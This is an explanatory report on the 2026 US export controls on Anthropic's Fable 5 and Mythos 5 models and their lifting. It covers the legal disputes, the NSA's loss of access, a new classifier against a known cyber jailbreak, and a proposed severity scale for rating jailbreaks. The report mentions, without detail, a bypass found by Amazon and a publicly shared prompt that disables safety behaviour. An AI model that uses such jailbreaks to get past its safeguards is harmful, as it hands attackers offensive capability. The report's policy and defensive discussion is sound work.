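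The members asked for a reply by June 26 and offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary. No reply has become public. On June 26, the department allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again.

In July, Kessler partly answered their question about procedure. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the controls had not gone through interagency review and, according to S&P Global, that no such review was required.

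That is a reasonable defence of a letter under section 744.22, but it does not address section 4817. The four members had asked how the government identified the technology, not who had to approve the letter. S&P Global's account does not record Kessler citing any earlier process that identified such models. If there was none, his testimony undermines one of the two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The department could still argue that interim controls exist for emergencies and that the full process can follow later. But it withdrew these controls after 18 days, and there is no sign that it had begun the full process.

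Members of both parties criticised how BIS was working. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before raising its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, as BIS wanted. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security, although he expected the government to write more rules for releases of frontier models.

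### Whether Fable 5 was already published

Section 734.7 of the EAR exempts software already widely available to the public. Harvard Law Review describes this as a plausible exemption for Anthropic, since anyone with an account could use Fable 5 from June 9. The exemption reflects the free speech principle that the government should not require a licence to share what everyone can already read.

Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers and sold a service, but the government cannot easily argue that it therefore published nothing, because the government also has to argue that giving access to the model releases it. If access released Fable 5 to a user in London, Anthropic had already released it to much of the world three days before the letter arrived. If access did not release the model, there was no export and the exemption is irrelevant.

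The government could respond by distinguishing the model's ordinary abilities, which the public could use, from the hacking skills that worried officials. Classifiers held those skills back, so Anthropic had never made them widely available. This is a fair answer, but it again shifts the argument from the model to particular outputs.

None of this helps with Mythos 5, which was never public.

### Other laws the government could have used

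Lutnick might have had more success with a different law, but each alternative has problems. Harvard Law Review examines one of them, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which is the basis of most American sanctions. Sanctions can cover services as well as goods, and the Treasury's measures against Russia already restrict some cloud services. But IEEPA does not let the government restrict "informational materials", a category that might include a model's answers. And the most relevant emergency declaration concerns foreign technology entering the United States, not American technology leaving it.

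Mayer Brown suggests that, within export law, BIS could use a temporary category on its control list. The agency would first identify the technical features that make a model dangerous, then publish a control on every model that has them. Developers would know the threshold, and BIS would have to apply it to Anthropic's competitors too. This would remove much of the objection to singling out one company, but it would not settle whether remote access is an export.

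### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, took these questions to court by suing the government in the federal district court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). The company uses Anthropic's models in its software, which helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. Anthropic was not a party to the case.

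Legion claimed that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual law for challenging federal agencies. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement in the meantime. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could not regain the ground it lost while the models were offline.

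The claim under ECRA was the most promising, because it raised the question of whether access is an export. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its outputs were informational materials, which IEEPA protects. That argument seems weaker, because Lutnick had relied on export law, which does not contain the same protection. The claim under the Administrative Procedure Act faced an obstacle too, because ECRA exempts the department's decisions from most of that act, including its provisions on judicial review. Legion would probably have had to show that the department had clearly exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, which is much harder than showing that it had acted unreasonably.

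No judge ruled on any of this, because the government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued and Legion dropped the case once it had access again. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reported the dismissal on July 31. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

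Legion might have been able to continue its lawsuit. Courts sometimes keep a case open after the government withdraws a measure it could easily reimpose, and the department had reserved the right to do so in its withdrawal letter. But a small company had little reason to pay for a test case after getting back what it wanted. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, never challenged the order in court and publicly thanked the administration for its cooperation while Legion was suing.

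### The law in December 2026

No court has ruled on whether using an AI model from abroad is an export. The August and September judgments in Anthropic's lawsuits concerned the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, which was made under other statutes. Congress has not settled the question either. The Remote Access Security Act was still pending at the end of June, and there is no indication that it has become law since. The Cloud Security Act would not settle the question, because it deals with rented chips and would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily.

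BIS came closer to regulating access to AI models in November, with a new rule on remote access to chips. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. It addresses Chinese companies that avoid chip controls by renting American chips in other countries. Exporters need a licence to export advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

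The rule requires a licence to ship the chips, although the government is concerned about what people later do with them over the internet. This fits the older view that remote use is not itself an export. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier position but doesn't entirely overturn it. But BIS may be moving towards a broader view. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule also contains "contestable assertions" about the legality of data centres that had already been serving Chinese companies remotely.

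The same rule formally removed the January 2025 control on model weights, so BIS now has less written law on AI models than it had on June 12. To restrict another model in the same way, it would have to send the developer a private letter and rely on the same disputed meaning of "export".

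## How parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5

Some American analysts at the NSA's headquarters in Maryland lost Mythos 5, even though the June 12 letter restricted exports and their use of the model there was not an export. The main reason is that Anthropic had switched the model off for every customer, and some NSA teams were using Mythos through Project Glasswing, as a bank or a software company would. That does not explain why the agency did not tell analysts about the loss until a week later, or why it may have kept an earlier version.

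### How the agency came to depend on Mythos

When Axios reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, Anthropic had given the model to about 40 organisations and named only 12. One source said the NSA was among the unnamed ones. It was unclear what the agency did with the model, though most organisations that had it were searching their own systems for flaws. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* later described another use, looking for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. Much of the US government and many of the foreign networks the NSA spies on run on those products, so a flaw in them could interest both the agency's defenders and its hackers.

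The NSA's parent department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the agency needed support from higher up. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles personally approved an arrangement for Anthropic to keep supplying it, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. The reason was partly a shortage of chips. Classified networks are cut off from the internet, so a model has to run on the government's own machines. Mythos could run on older chips, but the intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest ones to run current models from OpenAI and other companies.

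The contract under negotiation barred the model from processing Americans' data. It reportedly left out the "any lawful use" wording that had caused Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon to fail. The White House also approved $9 billion for classified data centres, which would eventually let the agencies run whichever models they liked. Congress still had to approve the spending, and the White House was meanwhile moving $800 million from other budgets to start buying computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat*.

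About six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA by early June to adapt Mythos for intelligence work, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026). Curry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* that the engineers were helping officials build custom applications, and that the work was reportedly also meant to support offensive operations. Neither account could establish whether the NSA had used Mythos in a live operation.

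The NSA therefore seems to have had at least two arrangements with Anthropic. Its red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, used Mythos under Project Glasswing. Other parts of the agency had, or were about to have, a separate contract for classified networks. The June 12 shutdown clearly affected Glasswing, but it is much less clear that it affected a model running on the NSA's own machines.

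Access across the government was also piecemeal. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that in April CISA had no access to Mythos Preview, while the NSA was already using it. CISA had full access by June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), although the National Cyber Director's office had not yet set clear limits on how CISA should use the model.

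### The reports of June 23

The New York Times first reported the loss. *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*, an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that the Baton Rouge Post republished, quotes some of the Times's wording. The Times wrote that the restrictions had "deprived" the NSA of a tool that had "impressed and alarmed" its analysts with its ability to find software weaknesses. In this account, the whole agency lost Mythos 5, which it had been using until the cutoff.

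DiMolfetta (2026) gave a more limited account that evening in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, for the government technology site Nextgov/FCW. Its sister site Defense One republished the story within hours. One of the story's two unnamed sources said some analysts had learned on Friday, June 19, that they would lose access to Mythos. The other said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. Neither is quoted on how many analysts lost the model or which units they worked in.

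Nextgov/FCW's headline for the story connected the loss to the supply-chain dispute, while Defense One's connected it to the White House's limits on the model. The story itself attributes the loss to the export controls, and the dates support that. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic by early March, and the NSA used Mythos for at least two months afterwards, so the designation alone cannot explain why analysts lost it in June.

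The explanation involving Project Glasswing came from Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of The Economist. He wrote on X that a US official had told him the NSA's red teams no longer had Mythos because their authority to use it came through Glasswing. Defense One repeated the post without independently confirming it. An official also told the Associated Press that the government's tests with Mythos had run through Glasswing, but this may have been the same official who spoke to Joshi.

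Together, these reports leave little doubt that some NSA staff lost access to Mythos 5. DiMolfetta's phrase "parts of" the NSA is safer than the Times's broader wording, because one of his sources described access the agency might have kept.

### The unexplained week

An analyst who used Mythos 5 on Anthropic's servers would have noticed the shutdown on the night of June 12, or by Monday morning at the latest. But DiMolfetta's source said that analysts learned on June 19 that they would lose access, which suggests they still had it then.

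The affected parts of the NSA might have been using a copy inside a classified network. Anthropic could not have switched that copy off remotely, so NSA staff or the company's engineers on site would have had to remove it. A week is a reasonable time for an agency to decide on that and do it. But Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only three days before the order, which left very little time to install it on a classified network unless the NSA had received it before the release.

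It is also unclear why export law would have required anyone to remove such a copy. The NSA hosts officers from allied intelligence services, and letting a British officer use the model could have counted as a deemed export. That would have been a reason to restrict those officers' accounts, but not to take the model away from American analysts. No one has reported that allied officers were a factor in the decision.

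The analysts may instead have been using Mythos Preview. The letter did not cover that model, and some of the earliest Glasswing members kept it throughout the shutdown, according to a June 19 Bloomberg report described in The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim*. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* also reported that selected American companies still had the preview version. Defense One's headline and opening specify Mythos 5, but its sentence about the Friday notice refers only to "Mythos".

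If so, the NSA may have withdrawn permission from its own staff. Joshi's official said the red teams had lost their *authority* to use Mythos, which they could lose even if their logins still worked. The department had barred Anthropic's products, so a team needed a legal basis for using one, and Glasswing had apparently provided it. Officials could have spent the week after June 12 deciding whether that basis still applied. This explanation fits the timing best, but it is only an inference, and it doesn't explain why NSA red teams would have had to give up a model that some private companies in the same programme kept.

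Alternatively, the notice may only have confirmed in writing what analysts had already found out, in which case "would lose" was a loose paraphrase.

The next day, The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) seemed to contradict this account, reporting that the NSA "has been authorised to keep using Mythos on classified networks". The article gives no date for the authorisation and is probably referring to Wiles's decision, which came before the export controls. It is therefore weak evidence that the model was still running on those networks in late June.

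### What Mythos did to classified systems

Reporters were looking into the NSA's use of Mythos partly because of a remark by Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, the day before the order, he said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Warner was arguing for mandatory government testing of advanced models before companies release them.

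The Economist quoted the remark on June 14, and people on social media soon turned it into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Joshi, who wrote the article, responded that it would be a mistake to take the words literally. The result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions", he wrote in a post quoted in Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. He regretted leaving out such caveats. He later added the US official's reply that Warner had misunderstood Rudd and that the work was a red-team exercise on internal networks. According to Joshi, the official accepted that Rudd had used the phrase about hours and weeks.

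This reply is a better correction of the rumour than of Warner, who had not said that outsiders attacked the government. Red teams are supposed to break into systems, but an authorised exercise in which Mythos got into almost every classified system within hours would still be alarming.

The Associated Press published a more useful correction on June 23. The official it cited said that Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, but that this did not mean Mythos had been able to exploit them in that time, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. A flaw may be hard to exploit, or may give an intruder nothing of value. Red teams also often start with access that a foreign hacker would first have to gain, which is a large advantage on a network cut off from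 the internet.

The remaining claim is much smaller than Warner's and rests on one unnamed official. Nobody has said publicly how many systems the red teams tested, how much of the work their human members did, or whether "almost all" came from Rudd or from Warner's memory of the conversation. The tests almost certainly used Mythos Preview, since Warner was speaking two days after the release of Mythos 5. They help explain why the NSA valued the Mythos models, but they do not show what Mythos 5 added.

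The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment to the Associated Press, and Rudd does not appear to have repeated or corrected the remark in public since. Warner did not return to it in August, when he and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration about the controls. They asked what part the NSA plays in judging models but did not mention that the agency had lost one (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Warner is better placed than almost anyone outside the executive branch to know how much that loss mattered. He may have left it out because it was minor, or because the details are classified.

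### How much the NSA lost

Defense One reported only that the change could disrupt at least some of the agency's work. The change most clearly affected the red teams' search for weaknesses in the government's own networks. No one has identified a test the NSA cancelled or a flaw it missed. Staff could keep repairing the flaws Mythos had already found, although they would have wanted the model back to check whether the repairs worked.

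At least some of the government's best testers had no access to Mythos 5 for about half of the 30 days that the June 2 executive order had set for work on network defence. The NSA had reportedly pushed for export controls, so it may have helped cause this. Its leaders may have thought the wider danger justified some disruption, or may not have expected controls on foreigners to affect their own staff.

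How long the interruption lasted depends on when it began and on which decision ended it.

| When the team lost access | If the June 26 approval covered it | If it had to wait until June 30 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12, with Anthropic's other customers | 14 days | 18 days |
| June 19, when analysts received notice | 7 days | 11 days |

On June 26 the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a group that *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) called trusted defenders. No report says whether the NSA's red teams were among them. From June 30 export controls no longer blocked anyone at the agency from using the model, but there is no public confirmation that the red teams regained access then either. If they had lost their legal authority as well as their accounts, someone in the government would have had to renew that authority. The Pentagon's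 designation of Anthropic was also still in force. The figures in the table are therefore minimums.

The loss was probably small. Unless the NSA received Mythos 5 early, it had the model for at most a few days. The model was only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, so a team that went back to Mythos Preview for two weeks would have lost little. The agency's separate contract for classified networks may have continued without interruption, and its human hackers are among the best in the world.

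The red teams may have been worse off, because Joshi's official said they had lost Mythos altogether. A private company could have switched to Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 the same evening, but a team working inside a classified network had fewer choices, because the chip shortage that made Mythos attractive to the NSA also kept out many of its competitors. For those teams, the shutdown probably meant at least a week or two without their best tool for finding flaws. This was a real setback, though there is no evidence that it left the government's networks seriously exposed.

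By late August the NSA was seeking access to "all" AI models, its deputy director said (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency by then had a leading role in the government's voluntary programme for testing new models, but the deputy director did not say which companies had joined.

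## How the controls were lifted and on what terms

The Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return before Fable 5, although Mythos 5 is the version without the cybersecurity safeguards. Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two letters, dated June 26 and June 30, to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that Brown had met Lutnick and other senior officials, and that Amodei had helped reduce friction by taking a hands-off role.

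### The June 26 letter

In the first letter, Lutnick found "appropriate safeguards" in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor reported that the approval covered more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Lutnick kept the power to change the list "at any time", according to Axios, and left the controls on Fable 5 in place.

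He credited Anthropic with "significant progress" on the risks, but Wingrove and Metz found it unclear what the company had done to satisfy him. A better classifier can hardly explain the decision, because Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity classifiers. The finding more likely concerned who would use the model. Officials could check a list of known institutions, but not every member of the public who might use Fable 5. Anthropic already knew who its Glasswing partners were on June 12, though, so the department could probably have approved such a list much sooner. The department's spokesman, Benno Kass, described two weeks as fast.

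### The June 30 letter

Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls on both models. He based the decision on BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The wording implies that the risks had fallen, but Lutnick did not publicly explain how. Anthropic's announcement that day included no new checks on who its users were, so a foreign intelligence service could still pose as an ordinary customer. If the risk had fallen, it was probably because the service would get less out of Fable 5 or the government would hear of misuse sooner.

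Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, listed three commitments that Lutnick cited. Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane pointed out that Lutnick had set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

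Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide through its own products on July 1 and planned to bring it back to the cloud resellers as quickly as possible. S&P Global later called the reversal partial, a description that fits the June 26 letter but not the June 30 one.

### The new classifier

Anthropic's main technical change was a new classifier for Fable 5, which it trained while working closely with the government. Anthropic said the classifier blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company said, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. CyberScoop reported a rate of 99.9%, a figure that does not appear in Anthropic's post.

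The rate applies to one known technique. Anthropic did not publish a result for variations on it, which an attacker would try next.

The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Opus 4.8 answers those instead. Anthropic promised to reduce these errors but did not say how many more there were, so outsiders cannot judge whether the classifier's benefits outweigh them. After the relaunch, the writer behind the security newsletter Resilient Cyber asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks and was switched to Opus 4.8, though one of the older classifiers may have been responsible.

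Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where people can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The administration had complained that Anthropic did not take Amazon's warning seriously, and these steps address that complaint more directly than the classifier does.

### What Anthropic promised

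In its June 30 post, Anthropic made further commitments, which go into more detail than the three in Lutnick's letter.

| Commitment | Where it appears | Stated consequence of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and address security risks | Lutnick's letter | The department may reimpose controls |
| Work with the government on release protocols | Lutnick's letter | The department may reimpose controls |
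| Report malicious activity | Lutnick's letter | The department may reimpose controls |
| Give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards | Anthropic's post | None |
| Report significant jailbreaks quickly and share the new safeguards for testing | Anthropic's post | None |
| Provide staff and computing power for joint research | Anthropic's post | None |
| Work towards a shared industry standard | Anthropic's post | None |

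All seven are voluntary in that no law requires them, but Anthropic accepted the first three under the threat of renewed controls. The line between the two groups may be less clear than the table suggests. Spencer Fane noted that the specific terms of the letter's commitments have not been disclosed, and officials could argue that a promise to work on release protocols includes early access.

The promise of early access covers models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. Anthropic did not say who decides which models qualify or how long the government will have them. It offered to have its technical staff work alongside government testers, and to show officials its reports on hackers and other threats before publishing them. It also promised dedicated teams and "significant" computing power for joint research, but did not say how much.

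Anthropic wrote that the commitments reflected both existing work and new proposals, and that for nearly two years it had worked with the government on testing models before release.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic also proposed a scale for rating how serious a bypass is, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In early July, it published an early draft of this Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

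An assessor scores a jailbreak on four measures and adds up the scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

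Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would rate as severe because the attacker would have gained a great deal. A jailbreak that gets the same answer from a model today provides no capability gain, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. Any jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. At the other end of the scale, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a CJS-4 example, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

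By the same reasoning, Amazon's bypass would score at or near the bottom if weaker models could match everything in the report. Officials could object that this score ignores what the technique might do on harder code. An assessor could partly address that objection, because the draft allows a rating to be raised above the calculated score, though never lowered. People who disagree about how dangerous the technique might be on harder code could therefore still disagree about its rating.

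Another problem is that jailbreaks are scored by comparison with available tools, so a given jailbreak scores lower as all models improve, even if attackers in general have become more dangerous. The score is sensible for deciding whether to fix one model first, but it would be a poor measure of total risk.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CISA recently stopped basing federal patching requirements on CVSS scores, which don't measure whether attackers are using a flaw. The newsletter argues that a jailbreak score needs similar context, since jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than jailbreaking an agent that controls a company's live systems. It also questions whether AI companies should own a scale that rates their own products,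 and suggests OWASP as the owner instead, a software security organisation that already has a broader AI scoring project. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project.

### Real improvements or a modest fix

A supporter of the controls can point to what changed in 18 days. On June 12, Anthropic had apparently not agreed to withdraw Fable 5 or accepted that the bypass was serious. By June 30, it had blocked the technique, set up a better way to receive reports and promised the government earlier access to its safeguards as well as its models. Officials had also made clear that they expected to be told about malicious activity. These changes are useful, and losing its two best models gave Anthropic a strong reason to make them quickly.

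The other reading is that the administration accepted a small fix for a small problem and returned to its earlier position. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, concluded that Anthropic had effectively restored the status quo, except that it promised to work more closely with the White House.

The second reading has better support on the technical question. CAISI reportedly found the original safeguards extraordinarily strong too, so the new classifier had little to improve. Anthropic mostly dropped the classifier with Fable 5.1 in September, so it was probably not essential to national security, even allowing for the progress of other models.

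The promises of access and reporting are worth more than the classifier. But officials were already designing a voluntary scheme for early access under the June 2 executive order, and Anthropic had been helping to develop that policy for weeks. The government may have got somewhat better terms, or got them sooner, by imposing the controls, but the public record does not show that it needed to take both models offline to get them.

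### OpenAI's staged release

The administration also restricted OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, but before its launch and without an export order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of approved partners. According to Axios, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

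OpenAI agreed, and on June 26, the day of Lutnick's first letter, it opened a preview to around 20 government-approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called this a short-term step and said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users.

Officials had some basis for treating GPT-5.6 like Anthropic's models. OpenAI reported that Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, although Sol had not produced a complete browser exploit by itself. The White House cleared GPT-5.6 after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives, and the company scheduled the general release for July 9, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

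The preview lasted 13 days, not much less than the 18 days of controls on Fable 5, but it did far less damage because nobody lost a model they were already using. OpenAI was not legally required to agree, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline. Spencer Fane cited the threat of such orders when it described the voluntary system as "coercive in practice".

### Glasswing partners outside the United States

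The June 26 approval did not cover foreign Glasswing partners, so they waited longer than the selected American organisations. On June 30 Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the "broader set of domestic and international partners", so some American partners were evidently waiting as well.

Lutnick's second letter removed the licence requirement for everyone, but Anthropic continued to consult officials about access, which suggests that they kept an informal say over who could use Mythos 5. On July 1 the company added a note that access to both models was "now restored", without mentioning the foreign partners. The partners may have regained Mythos 5 that day, but Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed it.

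Semafor reported that the interruption also left European officials and other allies frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said it showed why the European Union needed its own AI.

### Model releases since August

The government now has a standing procedure for new models but has not published it. A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the voluntary framework required by the June 2 order was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Companies reviewed it at the White House the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

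Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported some of the framework's contents. Companies and officials would keep the models in high-security environments and log who used them, and several officials would share the review. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had jointly commented on a draft, asking to keep running comparison tests during development without government interference, and that the White House accepted.

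The secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the framework corrects the faults of the June controls. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. It also says the government has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. It recommends adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres and having the government's standards institute publish the criteria.

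The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to obtain the framework and learn which companies were participating and what its legal basis was (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

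Amazon's researchers found their bypass after Fable 5 was on sale, so even a good review before release would not fully cover what happened in June. The public information about the framework does not explain what officials must do when a bypass is found after release, and the government does not appear to have adopted Anthropic's severity scale.

By December 2026, no second letter like the one of June 12 appeared to have become public, although Kessler told Congress in July that BIS could still send one. BIS sends such letters privately, so another developer could have received one without announcing it.

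## How the restrictions related to the Five Eyes warning

On June 22, while Anthropic was still negotiating for the return of its models, six cyber security officials from the Five Eyes countries published a joint warning about AI to company boards and executives (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). Many news reports linked the warning to the export controls, and some attributed to the officials claims they had not made.

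### The statement of June 22

Four of the signatories run a national cyber security centre: Stephanie Crowe in Australia, Rajiv Gupta in Canada, Catriona Robinson in New Zealand and Richard Horne in the United Kingdom. Each centre is part of its country's signals intelligence agency, the equivalent of the NSA. The other two signatories, David Imbordino of the NSA and Nick Andersen of CISA, were American. No one from the Commerce Department signed.

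The Five Eyes warning's main claim was that frontier models would "exceed current industry expectations" and fundamentally change both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said. It did not specify how many months, and it offered no test results or intelligence in support. It also said that AI was already helping less skilled attackers and shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.

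The officials recommended five practical actions:

1. Expose fewer systems to the internet and isolate those that don't need a connection.
2. Install security updates faster.
3. Deal with old systems that no longer receive updates.
4. Limit who can reach critical systems and check identities more strictly.
5. Rehearse for a break-in, on the assumption that one will happen.

The officials acknowledged that "these actions are not new" but considered them newly urgent. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) said the statement gave few details and mostly repeated core security advice. The Financial Times, in a passage quoted by The American Conservative, criticized the agencies for not making clear "what western governments themselves are doing" to make their countries safer. That criticism is fair, since the officials did not commit their own governments to any action.

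They also urged organisations to use AI in their defences, writing that adversaries were already using it to move faster and that "defenders must do the same". They suggested using it to find vulnerabilities earlier, improve software, watch for unusual behaviour and respond to incidents, but did not recommend a product.

The officials named no company, model or foreign country, and did not mention export controls. Basford Canales of the Guardian noted in *AI models capable of devastating attacks on governments and business months away* that they had named no models or companies, but other reports obscured this. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported that the alliance expected hacking abilities like those of Fable 5 and OpenAI's Daybreak to become broadly available within the year, but the two names and the one-year limit came from CyberScoop, not the officials. Stanciuc (2026), in *Five Eyes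 alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*, wrote that such AI was months "from public release", which the officials had not said either.

The officials predicted what frontier models would be able to do, not whether the public would soon have them. Fable 5 had already been on public sale and might return, so a prediction about public access would have sounded like a comment on the Commerce Department's decision.

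Representative Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, linked the warning to China, which the agencies had not mentioned. He told CyberScoop that the warning underscored what industry had been telling his committee, that China was months or even weeks from matching American frontier AI.

### Four explanations for the timing

The table gives four ways to understand the connection between the order and the warning, with the evidence that would support each. More than one could be true.

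| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The agencies were responding to the order | A draft begun after June 12, or a signatory who said so |
| The US government coordinated the two | Joint planning by the Commerce Department and the cyber agencies |
| Both were reactions to the same jump in hacking ability | Concern about the same models in both places before June 12 |
| The order undermined the warning | Defenders who could not follow the advice because of the order |

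### Whether the agencies were responding to the order

CNN's *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* (2026) reported that the Five Eyes' "rare call to action comes after" the US order, and the Guardian and The American Conservative gave the same sequence. The sequence is correct, but none of the three outlets cited an official who said that one had led to the other.

The agencies could have written the June statement in ten days. In December 2021, agencies from the same five countries published joint technical advice on the Log4Shell flaw within about two weeks of its disclosure, and the June statement's three pages of familiar advice should be easier to agree on. But the Log4Shell advice responded to an emergency, and without one, six agencies would probably take longer to settle their wording. No agency has said when work on the June statement began.

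The best clue that work on the statement started earlier comes from Australia. Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos* reports that, at the time of the ban, a spokesperson for the Australian Signals Directorate, Crowe's parent agency, said it was working with the United States and other partners on the "implications of frontier AI models". This closely matches the statement's subject, though the spokesperson did not mention a forthcoming publication.

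The warning's content doesn't look like a response to the order either. It doesn't discuss jailbreaks or the danger of relying on a model that another government can switch off, which officials reacting to the order might have raised. The closest it comes is saying that resilience "cannot depend on a single solution or technology". That line introduces defence in depth, the old principle of protecting a system with several layers, though someone who had just lost Fable 5 could read it as a hint about the order.

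The date is also less remarkable than it seems, because the Five Eyes publish joint warnings often enough that one will sometimes come soon after a related event by chance. The American Conservative noted that they had issued another warning less than three weeks earlier, about Chinese intelligence officers who posed as recruiters on professional networking sites.

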